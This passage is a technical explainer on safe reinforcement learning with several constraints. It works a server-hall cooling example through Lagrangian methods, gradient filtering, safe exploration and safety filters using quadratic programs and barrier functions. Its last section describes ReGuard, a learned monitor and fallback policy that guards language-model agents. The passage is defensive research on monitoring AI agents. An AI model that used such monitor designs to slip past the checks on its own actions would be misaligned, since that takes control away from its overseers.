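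The penalty for overheating is now twice as large as before, and excess pressure has no penalty. Restoring chiller power to cool the hall raises the pressure because of the coupling. If the pressure cost then climbs to 28, its multiplier goes from 0 to 0.3 and the agent starts to slow the pump. The costs can swing around their limits for some time. Once training settles, only active limits, meaning those whose cost is exactly at the limit, can have a positive multiplier, and the rest have a multiplier of 0.

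Unlike in SafeLife, the designer doesn't have to guess the penalty weights, but must choose the starting multipliers and the step size. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the method can be sensitive to both choices and unstable with several limits.

The method also fails if the limits are incompatible. Suppose the agent cannot lower the temperature cost below 30 without breaking the pressure limit. If it holds the cost at 30, the temperature multiplier grows by 0.5 each round and reaches about 500 after a thousand rounds. By then the task reward hardly affects the policy, and the agent still breaks a limit.

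### What an average permits

An agent whose episodes alternate between costs of 0 and 50 satisfies a limit of 25 on average cost per episode. Within an episode, 25 separate steps above the temperature limit produce the same total cost as 25 consecutive ones, though a server is more likely to survive the separate ones.

In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) object that an expected total spreads the danger of one moment over the whole run. For example, a self-driving car has to keep its distance from other traffic at every moment, because a collision can happen in a single step.

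Because costs are never negative, limiting the average cost to 0 requires practically every episode to have a cost of 0. But the cost can then never be below its limit, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. A few early accidents can therefore leave the agent permanently overcautious.

Lin and colleagues replace the cost limit with a set of safe states that the agent should never leave. An operator monitoring several variables could define this set as the states in which every variable is within its limit, so that one requirement covers them all. The agent has a regular controller, which keeps the running cost of the task low, and an emergency controller, which tries to keep the system in the safe set for as long as possible. If the chance of leaving the set is 1% per step, the chance of still being in it after $n$ steps is $0.99^n$. The emergency controller's score is the long-run rate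 at which the logarithm of this chance changes, here $\log 0.99$, or about −0.01 per step. The best possible score is 0. The emergency controller also plans for the worst action the regular controller could take, so its protection doesn't depend on the regular controller choosing safe actions.

The guarantee assumes that some emergency policy can keep every step inside the safe set whatever the regular controller does. If such a policy exists, the policy that training converges to stays inside the set forever with probability 1. The guarantee doesn't cover exploration during training or a policy trained for only a finite time. The algorithm stores a value for every combination of safe state and actions, which is feasible only in small worlds. The 50 sensor readings in the Trane trials, rounded to ten levels each, would give $10^{50}$ states. Lin and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid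 world and on a simulated car with a fixed layout of obstacles.

Another way to make limits hold at every step is to correct each action just before the agent carries it out. Limits on average cost still matter because most training methods enforce them.

### Limits that push in different directions

In 2023 many training methods handled only one cost. Yao and colleagues asked why adding more made learning so much harder, and looked for the answer in the gradients. The gradient of a cost is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises that cost fastest, so training pushes the policy the opposite way. To compare two gradients, they use cosine similarity, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Two limits are

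- conflicting if the similarity is at or below a negative threshold $-\sigma$,
- redundant if it is at or above a positive threshold $\kappa$,
- independent if it lies within a small distance $\eta$ of 0.

Whether two limits are labelled redundant or conflicting depends on the current policy and can change as the policy learns. In a driving example, staying in lane is redundant with avoiding a collision but conflicts with keeping above a minimum speed.

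In the server hall example, suppose the policy's only parameters are the two commands and the costs are the changes in temperature and pressure. The gradients are then the rows of the effects matrix, $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$, and their similarity is $-1/\sqrt{2}$, or about −0.71. The limits conflict, but they are compatible, since $(1, 1)$ satisfies both. Whether training reaches a safe command depends on the ratio of the multipliers. If they are equal, the gradients add up to $(0, 1)$. The chiller components cancel, so training only slows the pump, and the overheating continues. If the temperature multiplier is twice the pressure multiplier, the sum is $2(1, 0) + (-1, 1) = (1, 1)$. Training then cuts both commands equally, which leads from the unsafe proposal $(2, 2)$ to $(1, 1)$.

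Yao and colleagues say that conflicting or redundant limits are not a problem in principle, because simply averaging the gradients should lead to the best policy. Problems arise while the agent is still learning from its own trials. Redundant limits push the agent in the same direction several times over, which makes it too cautious. Conflicting limits can trap it near its starting point, where any move that helps with one limit works against another.

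GradS addresses this by filtering the limits' gradients at each update. It shuffles the limits, keeps the first one's gradient, and then keeps each later gradient only if its similarity to every gradient already kept lies between $-\sigma$ and $\kappa$. Finally, it picks one of the kept gradients at random and multiplies it by the fraction of limits whose gradients were kept. In the server hall, with both thresholds at 0.5, only the gradient of the first limit in the shuffle would be kept, and it would be halved. Over many updates, both limits' gradients would be used.

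The convergence proof assumes that some policy meets every limit and that the gradients are bounded and smooth. Even then, it shows only that the policy gets near a point where the cost gradient is zero, and the possible error grows with the average number of limits that GradS discards. Yao and colleagues consider this error useful because it can help the policy escape a bad local solution.

The tests of GradS used simulated robots from two public test suites, Bullet-Safety-Gym and Safety-Gymnasium. The robots had to follow a circle or reach a goal. One cost counted boundary crossings or collisions, and another counted steps above a maximum speed. Harder versions added a third cost for steps below a minimum speed, which tends to conflict with the maximum. The circle results below are averages over four standard learning algorithms, each run with five random seeds. The worst cost is the highest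 ratio of a cost to its limit, so a value above 1 is a breach.

| Which limits affect each update | Drone, two limits: reward | Worst cost | Car, three limits: reward | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, equally | 230 | 0.84 | 22 | 2.94 |
| One at random | 425 | 2.21 | 213 | 1.44 |
| The most violated | 242 | 0.84 | 5 | 2.73 |
| GradS | 367 | 0.92 | 197 | 0.72 |

With two limits, weighting both equally was safe but gave up much of the reward, as expected when limits are redundant. With three, equal weighting failed to earn reward or stay safe. Picking a limit at random earned the most reward by breaking the limits. GradS came close to that reward on the car while keeping the average worst cost below 1.

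Other results are less clear. The GradS car's worst cost averaged 0.72 overall, but 1.18 with one of the four algorithms. On the two-limit circle tasks, GradS's worst cost averaged 1.10 with a ball and 1.11 with a car, slightly over the limit. When a car had to reach a goal under two limits, picking a limit at random did marginally better than GradS on both measures, with a reward of 31.4 against 30.6 and a worst cost of 1.03 against 1.11.

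Yao and colleagues also increased the number of limits in one task and found that GradS kept performing well while the alternatives failed to learn safe policies. But they made the extra limits by adding speed thresholds and boundaries similar to the existing ones, which suits GradS because it is built to discard near-duplicates. A real plant's limits may differ far more from one another. Comparing every pair of limits also takes computation, and the 24 limits on sensor readings in the Trane trials would give 276 pairs.

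### Exploring when reward and cost conflict

GradS compares gradients in the space of the policy's parameters, which can number in the thousands or millions. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) compares them in the space of actions instead, while the agent is gathering data. Its method, COX-Q, is off-policy, meaning the agent can learn from records that other policies produced, including its own earlier ones. The agent therefore needs fewer trials, but the policy that explores differs from the policy being trained. A safety limit on the trained policy therefore does not limit accidents during exploration.

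COX-Q estimates how a small change in the action would alter future reward and future cost. When the expected cost is within its limit, the agent explores towards higher reward. When the expected cost exceeds the limit, the agent starts from the Lagrangian direction, $g_r - \lambda g_c$, where $g_r$ and $g_c$ are the gradients of the reward and the cost. If that direction would lower the reward or raise the cost, COX-Q replaces it with the nearest direction that does neither.

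Suppose that in the server hall each unit of chiller power saved is worth 2 and each unit of extra pump speed costs 1. The reward gradient is then $(2, -1)$. If temperature is the cost, its gradient is $(1, 0)$, and a multiplier of 3 gives

$$(2, -1) - 3\,(1, 0) = (-1, -1)$$

This direction cools the hall but loses reward, since $2 \times (-1) + (-1) \times (-1) = -1$. If the agent explores equally widely with both commands, the nearest direction that loses no reward is $(-0.6, -1.2)$. In this direction, the chiller works harder, the pump slows down more, and the temperature falls by 0.6 while the electricity bill stays the same.

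The pressure also falls by 0.6, and COX-Q cannot check whether that is acceptable. It resolves conflicts only between the reward and one cost. A second rule shortens the exploratory step so that the expected cost stays within the limit. If the expected cost is 3 units below the limit and each unit of movement adds 2, the agent may move by at most 1.5. Both rules assume that the agent estimates its costs accurately.

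Li and colleagues tested COX-Q with one cost at a time. The limit was 5 for simulated robots that had to stay below a certain speed and 10 for robots that had to avoid hazards on the way to a goal. COX-Q kept the cost of exploration near or below the limit in the speed tasks. In the navigation tasks, accidents were rare, so the agent underestimated their cost early in training and broke the limit. Reward and cost conflicted in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps of those tasks, and the exploration rules made little difference because the main obstacle was the cost estimate.

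In simulated driving, the limit was set at 0.01, so low that the agent would always count as over it and conflicts would be frequent. After training, each method drove 2,000 test episodes per scenario. At an intersection without traffic lights, the COX-Q car collided 12 times, while the four alternatives collided between 18 and 183 times. At a T-junction, COX-Q collided 21 times and the others between 28 and 195 times. Each method was trained only once per scenario, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. During training, one of the alternatives, CAL, had fewer collisions and departures from the road than COX-Q in all three scenarios, for example 739 against 1,123 at the intersection.

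Collisions, leaving the road and serious traffic violations each incurred a cost of 10 and counted towards the same limit. Without discounting, the 14 unsafe episodes at the intersection give an average cost of 0.07, seven times the nominal limit. Combining the hazards into a single total also prevents the designer from holding collisions to a stricter standard than traffic violations.

### Staying within the limits from the first episode

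An agent that initially knows nothing about a plant has to learn which policies are safe by running them, and the first one it tries may break a limit. To avoid any violations during learning, the agent therefore needs a policy that the designers already know is safe.

Many proofs in this field rely on Slater's condition, which requires that a single policy can keep every cost strictly below its limit. If the condition holds, the limits are compatible and the multipliers don't have to grow forever. But the condition doesn't identify the policy, so an agent has to find it before it can run it.

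Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, assume at first that the agent knows a safe policy and that policy's average costs. For a car they suggest a cautious rule-based controller, and a cooling plant's existing controller could serve the same purpose. Their algorithm, CSTRL, adds an uncertainty margin to its estimates of reward and cost, so unfamiliar actions appear both more rewarding and more costly. The margins shrink as data accumulate, halving each time the number of observations quadruples.

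Before each episode, CSTRL chooses at random between the safe policy and a new candidate. Write $C_i$ for the pessimistic estimate of the candidate's cost and $\gamma_i$ for the safe policy's cost. The probability of running the safe policy is

$$\psi = \max_i \frac{C_i - d_i}{C_i - \gamma_i}$$

where any limit that the candidate already meets contributes 0. Suppose both cost limits are 25. The safe policy has a temperature cost of 10 and a pressure cost of 20, and the candidate's pessimistic estimates are 40 and 28. Temperature requires a probability of $15/30 = 0.5$ and pressure requires $3/8 = 0.375$, so CSTRL uses 0.5. The average temperature cost is then at most 25 and the average pressure cost at most 24. One random choice covers all the limits, and the most demanding limit sets the odds.

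Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy CSTRL runs has zero violation. A policy here includes the random choice between the safe policy and a candidate, so the guarantee limits the average cost over that choice. In the example, half of the episodes run a candidate whose temperature cost may average 40. In the first episode, the candidate picks its actions at random, and CSTRL assumes the highest possible costs. If an episode has 100 steps, that is 100 for each cost, and the pressure limit sets the probability of running the safe policy at $75/80$. The agent therefore has a one in sixteen chance of controlling the server hall at random for a whole episode, which still counts as zero violation. A version with stepwise limits applies each limit to the cost at one particular step, also averaged over possible runs.

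CSTRL also handles several objectives, such as saving electricity and reducing wear on the pump. It keeps the safety limits separate from these objectives, because otherwise the designer's choice of weights would determine whether the agent stayed within the limits. It also compares safe policies only with one another. If unsafe policies were included in the comparison and deleted afterward, a safe policy that lost to an unsafe one on both electricity and wear would already have been dropped, even though it might be the best one left. The designer gives each objective a weight, and the algorithm looks for a policy that keeps the largest weighted shortfall small, measuring each shortfall from the best that any safe policy achieves on that objective. A second version explores before anyone has chosen the weights and can then compute a policy for any weights without further trials.

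The distance from the best safe policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes, so halving it takes four times as many. One term in the bound also grows with

$$\max_i \frac{H^2}{(d_i - \gamma_i)^2}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. In the example, pressure leaves the least room, and the factor is $(100/5)^2 = 400$. If the safe policy had a pressure cost of 24, the factor would be 10,000. The number of limits itself enters the bound only through a logarithm. Twenty limits are therefore not much harder than two, provided that the safe policy has comfortable room under all of them.

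If the agent knows the safe policy but not its costs, it can measure them by running that policy repeatedly, still without violating the limits. With the example's figures, a total of 100,000 episodes and a 5% chance of failure, the measuring phase is proven to take at most about 53,000 episodes. At one step every five minutes, as in the Trane trials, that maximum is about 50 years. A plant with long operating records might be able to estimate the costs from those instead.

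If the agent knows neither a safe policy nor its costs, it has to search for one and may break the limits while searching. Li and colleagues prove that all of the violation occurs during this search and that its total stays below a constant, however long the agent continues afterwards. Their results hold for any number of limits in worlds with finitely many states and actions. The paper contains no experiments, so nobody has yet shown how the algorithm behaves on a simulated plant with even two limits.

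## Correcting each action so that every limit holds

Under CSTRL, a run can still overheat the hall if other runs make up for it. A safety filter checks each action just before the agent carries it out. If the action would break a limit, the filter replaces it with the closest action that keeps every variable within its limit. The filter works with any policy, including one that is still learning, because it needs only the proposed action and a model of how actions affect the variables.

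Write $\hat a$ for the proposed action. With the effects matrix $E$ and the headrooms $h$, the filter solves

$$\min_a \ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad E a \le h$$

The corrected action is the solution to a quadratic program, which minimises the squared distance from the proposed action under linear limits. If any action satisfies all the limits, exactly one such action is closest to the proposal.

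### A formula for one active limit

*OptLayer* (2017) put a solver for this kind of program at the end of a robot's policy network. The solver usually converged in about five iterations. Dalal and colleagues objected that running a solver for every action took a lot of computation, and that experts had to write out the robot arm's physical constraints by hand. Their method learned the rows of the matrix from records of random actions and replaced the solver with a formula.

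The formula assumes that at most one limit is active after the correction. For each limit $i$, with row $E_i$ and headroom $h_i$, it computes a multiplier:

$$\lambda_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{E_i \cdot \hat a - h_i}{E_i \cdot E_i}\right)$$

The numerator is the amount by which the proposal would exceed the limit. The filter picks the limit with the largest multiplier and subtracts that multiple of its row from the proposal:

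$$a = \hat a - \lambda_i E_i$$

These multipliers are prices like those in the Lagrangian method, except that the filter computes new ones for each action.

Dalal and colleagues defend the assumption for an agent that moves among obstacles, because usually only one obstacle is nearest. They tested it on four simulated tasks. In two, the agent set the velocity of a ball that chased a moving target along a line or inside a cube. In the other two, it fired the thrusters of a spaceship in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. An episode ended if the ball or spaceship touched a boundary.

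The experiments compared three versions of DDPG, a standard learning algorithm for continuous commands: one with no protection, one with a penalty for coming near a boundary, and one with the filter. Six widths of the penalised zone were tried, and the best was kept for each task. Over ten training runs per task, the filtered agent never crossed a boundary. With the penalty, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation whatever the width. On the spaceship tasks, only the filtered agent learned to reach the target, because the others kept crashing before they could find it.

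The zero count depends partly on a safety margin. The ball's true boundaries were at 0 and 1 in each direction, but the filter began correcting at 0.1 and 0.9. The spaceship had a margin of 0.05 from each wall in a corridor of width 1. The limits in the ball tasks also interact little, since each velocity command moves the ball along only one axis, so steering away from one wall doesn't push it towards another.

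The learned model's accuracy was a poor guide to safety. When Dalal and colleagues collected records by repeating a single random action throughout each episode, rather than varying the actions, the model predicted the records better but the filter protected the agent less well.

### Solving for all the limits together

In the server hall, the one-limit formula leads to the same mistake as in the first example. For the proposal $(2, 2)$, with the same headrooms of 1 and 0.5, the temperature multiplier is $(2 - 1)/1 = 1$ and the pressure multiplier is 0. The formula subtracts $(1, 0)$ and returns $(1, 2)$, which breaks the pressure limit.

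The full program has to consider that both limits may be active. With two limits there are only four possibilities, and a filter can try them all:

| Limits assumed active | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (2, 2) | temperature over by 1 |
| Temperature | (1, 2) | pressure over by 0.5 |
| Pressure | (1.75, 2.25) | temperature over by 0.75 |
| Both | (1, 1.5) | both exactly at their limits |

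The last row is the answer. Its multipliers are 1.5 for temperature and 0.5 for pressure, and they account for the whole correction:

$$(2, 2) - 1.5\,(1, 0) - 0.5\,(-1, 1) = (1, 1.5)$$

The temperature multiplier is larger than in the one-limit formula because the two rows partly oppose each other, the same conflict that slowed training. Correcting the pressure raises the chiller command by 0.5, and the temperature correction has to cancel that increase as well.

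Repeating the one-limit formula also approaches the answer if each correction can change both commands. From $(1, 2)$, the pressure correction gives $(1.25, 1.75)$ and the next temperature correction gives $(1, 1.75)$. The pressure is now 0.25 over its limit instead of 0.5, and each further round halves the excess. After ten rounds the excess is about 0.0005, which still breaches the limit unless the designer adds a margin.

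Dalal and colleagues suggest another way around the assumption, by merging several signals into one, such as the distance to the nearer of two walls. This worked about as well as separate signals in their simplest task, but they left merging more than a few for later work. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a set of tools for testing safe driving methods, combined its hazards into one cost so that the formula would apply. A merged signal suits the hall poorly, because the filter needs the separate rows to calculate that slowing the pump makes room for the temperature correction.

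Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, dropped the assumption that at most one limit is active at a time, because it fails when agents must avoid one another. If agent A is about to hit agent B, then B is also about to hit A, so at least two limits are active. They used a numerical solver for three agents with six collision limits, and the agents did not collide in training or testing under normal conditions.

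Trying every combination is feasible when the commands are few. Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues (2026), in *CALOS*, filter the three torques that turn a simulated quadrotor drone. Four limits keep its roll and pitch within 60° in either direction, and a fifth condition requires its rotational energy to decay. With three commands, at most three independent limits can be active at once. The filter therefore has to try no more than

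$$\binom{5}{0} + \binom{5}{1} + \binom{5}{2} + \binom{5}{3} = 1 + 5 + 10 + 10 = 26$$

combinations. It can try them in parallel, which matters because training ran 4,096 simulated drones at once.

Cesareo and colleagues also tried applying the conditions one after another. Their sequential filter corrected the tilt, scaled all the torques down until the energy condition held, and then checked the tilt again. A drone far off course has a large energy term, so the scaling cut the torques almost to zero when the drone needed them most. In a test where the drones started well away from a circular path not used in training, the average error was 0.352 metres with the sequential filter and 0.042 metres with the joint filter.

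With the joint filter, drones on the training path had no roll violations from a normal start. When they started far from the path, however, some rolled to 99.9°, and violations lasted up to nine steps in a row, even though the program had a solution at every step. The solution keeps only the predicted tilt within its limit, so the prediction must have been wrong or the drone must have failed to carry out the command. The program sets no upper bound on torque, so it may have commanded more than the motors could supply. A simpler filter with only the four tilt limits had fewer violations in the same test and a maximum roll of 68.7°.

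Training with a filter can also change the policy itself. When Cesareo and colleagues switched off the exact filter after training, the policy followed the training path with an average error of 0.067 metres, compared with 0.157 metres for a policy trained without a filter. They don't report how often the policy violated the limits in that test, so the result doesn't show whether it could stay within them without the filter.

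### Limiting how fast headroom is used

The program so far allows an action to use all the headroom in a single step. A control barrier function adds a speed limit. It is a function of the state that is positive inside the limit and zero at its edge, and the headroom is the simplest example. The filter requires

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the headroom changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The less headroom remains, the more slowly the agent may use it. Headroom qualifies as a control barrier function only if, in every state, some command can satisfy this rule.

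For an agent that acts in steps, the requirement becomes $Ea \le \gamma h$, with a rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If the pressure has a headroom of 0.5 and the rate is 0.4, one step may use at most 0.2. If it uses all of that, 0.3 is left, and the next step may use at most 0.12. The headroom shrinks by at most 40% per step, so it never reaches zero. At the same rate, the temperature may change by at most 0.4 and the pressure by at most 0.2, so the filter changes the proposal $(2, 2)$ to $(0.4, 0.6)$.

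The speed limit matters most when a system has inertia. Suppose that the hall is warming by 0.6 per step, the headroom is 1.1, and the agent can reduce the warming by at most 0.2 per step. A filter that checks only one step ahead lets the agent carry on, because a rise of 0.6 leaves a headroom of 0.5. But after that step, the agent can no longer keep the hall within the limit. Even with the strongest cooling, the hall will warm by another 0.4 and then 0.2 before it stops, a total of 0.6, which is more than the remaining headroom. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues note the same danger in their method, where an agent can take only valid actions and still reach a state from which it cannot recover.

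With a rate of 0.4, the filter would have acted a step earlier. A headroom of 1.1 allows a rise of 0.44, so the agent has to start cooling at once. The temperature then rises by 0.4 and 0.2 and stops 0.5 below the limit. A rate of 0.9 would have been too high, since it allows the rise of 0.6 that leads to the same breach. The designer therefore has to match the rate to how quickly the agent can stop the change, which requires a good model of the plant, including hidden quantities such as heat stored in the walls. Robust versions of the filter add a margin for errors in the model.

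In many machines, a command affects a monitored variable only through other quantities. A drone's thrust, for example, changes its vertical acceleration, which changes its speed and then its height. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, handle such cases by applying the rule more than once. The first rule limits how fast the drone may approach its maximum height. The second, which depends on thrust, limits how fast the drone may use up its margin under the first. The guarantee holds only if the drone starts in a state that satisfies both rules, so it does not cover a drone that starts just below the maximum height and is climbing fast.

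### When no action satisfies every limit

Suppose that the servers also need a minimum flow of water, which requires the agent to raise the pump speed by at least 1.8. The action $(1, 1.5)$ satisfies the temperature and pressure limits, $(1, 2)$ satisfies temperature and flow, and $(2, 2)$ satisfies pressure and flow. No action satisfies all three, because the temperature limit caps $a_1$ at 1, and the pressure limit then caps $a_2$ at 1.5, below the 1.8 that the flow limit requires.

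Checking the limits in pairs therefore cannot establish that they are compatible. Adding all three inequalities can show that they are not. Written as upper limits, they are

$$a_1 \le 1, \qquad -a_1 + a_2 \le 0.5, \qquad -a_2 \le -1.8$$

The commands cancel on the left and the right sides add up to −0.3, which gives 0 ≤ −0.3, and no action can satisfy that. In general, linear limits are incompatible exactly when they can be multiplied by non-negative weights and added so that the commands cancel and the right side is negative. A computer can search for such weights efficiently.

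One response is to rank the limits and let the least important give way:

| Limit that gives way | Action | Size of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | (1, 1.8) | 0.3 over |
| Flow | (1, 1.5) | 0.3 short |
| Temperature | (1.3, 1.8) | 0.3 over |

If the pipes can take a little extra pressure, an operator would probably choose the first row.

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues let the program relax the limits itself. Each limit gets an allowance $\epsilon_i \ge 0$ for exceeding it, and the program charges a penalty $\rho$ for every unit. With the same half in front of the distance as before, the program becomes

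$$\min_{a,\,\epsilon} \ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \rho \sum_i \epsilon_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad E a \le h + \epsilon$$

If the limits are compatible and $\rho$ is larger than every multiplier, the relaxed program gives the same answer as the strict one. In the original hall the largest multiplier was 1.5, so a penalty of 1 would be too low. The filter would return $(1.25, 1.75)$ and overheat the hall even though a safe action was available. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues set the penalty at 1,000 and observed only rare violations across simulations that included random disturbances and unsafe starting positions.

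If the penalties are equal, the program can break a limit that the operator would rather keep. With the minimum flow in force, every row of the table has a total excess of 0.3 and so the same penalty. The program then chooses the row closest to the proposal, which is $(1.3, 1.8)$, and overheats the hall. Which limit it breaks therefore depends on the proposal that needed correcting. An operator who would rather exceed the pressure limit has to give it a smaller penalty than the others.

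*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends strict limits where one violation would be catastrophic, such as a collision or a dangerous voltage, and soft limits where the system can recover. It advises using soft penalties during training and a strict filter when the agent acts. A strict filter also needs a fallback for when no action satisfies every limit. In that case, the drone filter in *CALOS* would have output the policy's uncorrected torques, clamped to the motors' limits, though this never happened in the tests.

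It is safer to switch to a prepared fallback, such as the rule-based controller in the Trane trials. The fallback cannot satisfy incompatible limits either, so the system has to switch while the fallback still has enough margin to act. If bringing the hall under control takes three steps, switching when the limits first clash may be two steps too late.

*Using Finite-Time Control to Synthesize Dynamic Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Turpin-Aguayo, Freire and Nicotra, 2026) builds that timing into the filter. At every moment, the filter keeps a plan for bringing the system to a safe resting state within a fixed time $T$ without breaking any limit on the way. The filter allows the agent's command only if such a plan will still exist afterwards. The program always has a solution because the filter can fall back on the plan.

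The proof assumes an exact model of a linear system, at least one resting state strictly inside all the limits, and a start from which the system can safely reach such a state. Turpin-Aguayo and colleagues tested the filter on a linear model of an F-16 fighter moving from cruise into a climb. Every version enforced the limits. The aircraft reached its target more slowly with plans of 0.05 seconds than with an earlier backup filter. Longer plans made it faster than the earlier filter, but extending them beyond 0.2 seconds helped little. Longer plans take longer to compute. A plan of 0.5 seconds took 14.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 6.5 for the earlier filter.

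### Proving compatibility in advance

Operators would rather learn that limits clash before the plant is running. Cohen and colleagues prove that the limits are always compatible when the system has as many monitored variables as commands, each variable has a lower and an upper limit, and the effects matrix is invertible. Invertibility means that for any combination of changes in the variables, there is a command that produces it.

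The original server hall meets the condition. The agent can change temperature by $x$ and pressure by $y$ with the command $(x, x + y)$, so it can satisfy both limits whatever the headrooms. The minimum flow adds a third variable but no third command, so the guarantee no longer applies.

Cohen and colleagues also obtain a simple formula by measuring the distance between effects instead of commands. The proposal $(2, 2)$ would change temperature and pressure by $(2, 0)$. The formula cuts the first change to 1, keeps the second at 0, and returns the command that produces them, $(1, 1)$. This command is further from the proposal than $(1, 1.5)$, but its effects are closer to the proposal's. It also saves more electricity. If each unit of chiller power saved adds 2 and each unit of pump speed subtracts 1, as in the exploration example, $(1, 1)$ is worth 1 and $(1, 1.5)$ is worth 0.5, so a filter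 that stays close to the proposal does not necessarily find the most useful safe action.

The result assumes that commands can be as large as necessary, and it restricts which variables the designer can choose. The example is a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has two commands, thrust and turning force. The designer can limit its height and tilt together, but limiting its height and horizontal position is harder, because tilt has to be one of the two chosen variables. The tilt must also stay below 90°, because at that angle thrust no longer affects height.

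*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) allows for bounded commands and for more limits than commands. It groups limits that depend on the same combination of commands. Each limit in a group sets either a minimum or a maximum for that combination, so the limits are compatible if the highest minimum is no greater than the lowest maximum. If the groups are independent and the machine can produce each combination separately within its own range, the designer can check the groups one at a time.

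The aircraft example has three limits and two commands, for the ailerons and the rudder. The limits are 2 degrees per second on roll rate, 0.25 degrees on sideslip and 0.008 g on sideways load. Sideslip and load depend on the rudder in the same way and form one group. A filter that covered only roll rate and sideslip kept both within their limits, but the load reached 0.00975 g, about 22% over its limit. A filter that covered all three kept the load to 0.00771 g with the same two commands. This result is encouraging, but the proofs don't guarantee it, because they apply to the linear model used in the design and the simulated aircraft was nonlinear.

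Mousavi and colleagues also distinguish conflicts that tuning can remove from those it cannot. In the server hall, if the minimum increase in pump speed were 0.8 instead of 1.8, a barrier rate of 0.4 would still cause a conflict, because the temperature and pressure rules would allow an increase of at most 0.6. Raising the rate to 0.54 would allow 0.81 and remove the conflict. With a minimum of 1.8, no rate up to 1 is enough, because even the full headroom allows only 1.5. Raising the rate also doesn't help when a variable has no headroom left, because the rate is multiplied by the headroom, which is zero.

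These checks have to cover every state the system may reach. Mousavi, Tan and Ames (2026), in *From Vertices to Convex Hulls*, show when a designer can check a few corner states and infer that the limits are compatible everywhere between them. In the server hall, for example, the action $(1, 1.5)$ is safe with headrooms of $(1, 0.5)$, and $(0.2, 1.1)$ is safe with headrooms of $(0.2, 0.9)$. Halfway between the two states, the headrooms are $(0.6, 0.7)$, and the average action, $(0.6, 1.3)$, uses exactly that much headroom. This inference requires effects that add up linearly, or similar conditions. If a plant has a valve that sticks, the average of two safe actions could be unsafe.

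### A filter for language-model agents

A language-model agent usually has no effects matrix, and its actions are text. The common safeguard is a classifier that reads proposed actions and blocks any that look unsafe. Pandya, Bland and colleagues argue in *From Refusal to Recovery*, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), that blocking can itself be dangerous. For example, an agent that refuses to steer while a car approaches an obstacle will cause a crash.

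Their guardrail, ReGuard, learns both a monitor and a fallback policy. The designer supplies a margin $\ell(s)$, the distance between state $s$ and failure, which corresponds to headroom. The value of a situation is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from then on:

$$V = \max_{\pi} \, \min_{t \ge 0} \, \ell(s_t)$$

If the value is negative, failure is unavoidable. The monitor estimates this value for each proposed action, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards. If the estimate is positive, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the fallback policy chooses a different one. Pandya and colleagues trained the monitor and the fallback policy together by reinforcement learning in simulators, starting from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model.

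A shopping task shows why the monitor has to look several steps ahead. An agent had to bring a cart of seven items, costing \$469.89, under a budget of \$50 by removing at most five of them. An unprotected Llama model with 8 billion parameters first removed items costing \$68.50, \$23.95 and \$14.47. Each removal brought the total closer to the budget, but after the third, the lowest total the agent could reach with its two remaining removals was \$50.99. It finished at \$118.98, while ReGuard finished at \$40.94 from the same cart. Over eight starting carts, ReGuard succeeded with seven, as did GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. The unprotected Llama models succeeded with four or five. Eight carts are too few to rank methods whose results differ by only one or two carts.

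In the driving tests, the agent read a text description of the road and chose whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. The margin was the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, so a single number covered every hazard.

| Guardrail | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Fallback trained on a language model's judgement of each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
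| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard performed fairly close to the version with access to the true state, but it still failed on nearly one drive in five. Its monitor overestimated how well the fallback policy could recover, and recognised only 56% of the actions from which that policy then failed to do so.

Pandya and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict whether the next action would cause a crash, and paired it with separately trained fallback policies. One of these policies had reached the goal in 81.9% of drives when it did all the steering, a higher rate than ReGuard's. It did not substantially improve the results as a fallback for the classifier, because the classifier predicted a crash when it was one step away and no steering could prevent it. ReGuard's monitor learns which situations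 its own fallback can still recover from, so it can intervene earlier.

In the last domain, ReGuard advised a driver played by another language model. The experimenters told ReGuard which way the driver should steer, so the test measured only whether its wording persuaded the driver. With an ordinary driver, safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2% and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who listened only to urgent advice, safe arrivals rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, but more than half of the drives still failed. ReGuard intervened in 62% of the steps with the first driver and 72% with the second.

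For an agent with several monitored variables, the margin could be the smallest distance between any variable and its limit, once the designer has put degrees, bars and dollars on a common scale. Pandya and colleagues did not test a mix of variables like this. Training also needs a simulator that reports failures reliably, which many office tasks lack. ReGuard learns its monitor and fallback for one fixed set of limits, whereas a quadratic program can take new limits at every step.

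## Giving each monitored variable its own command

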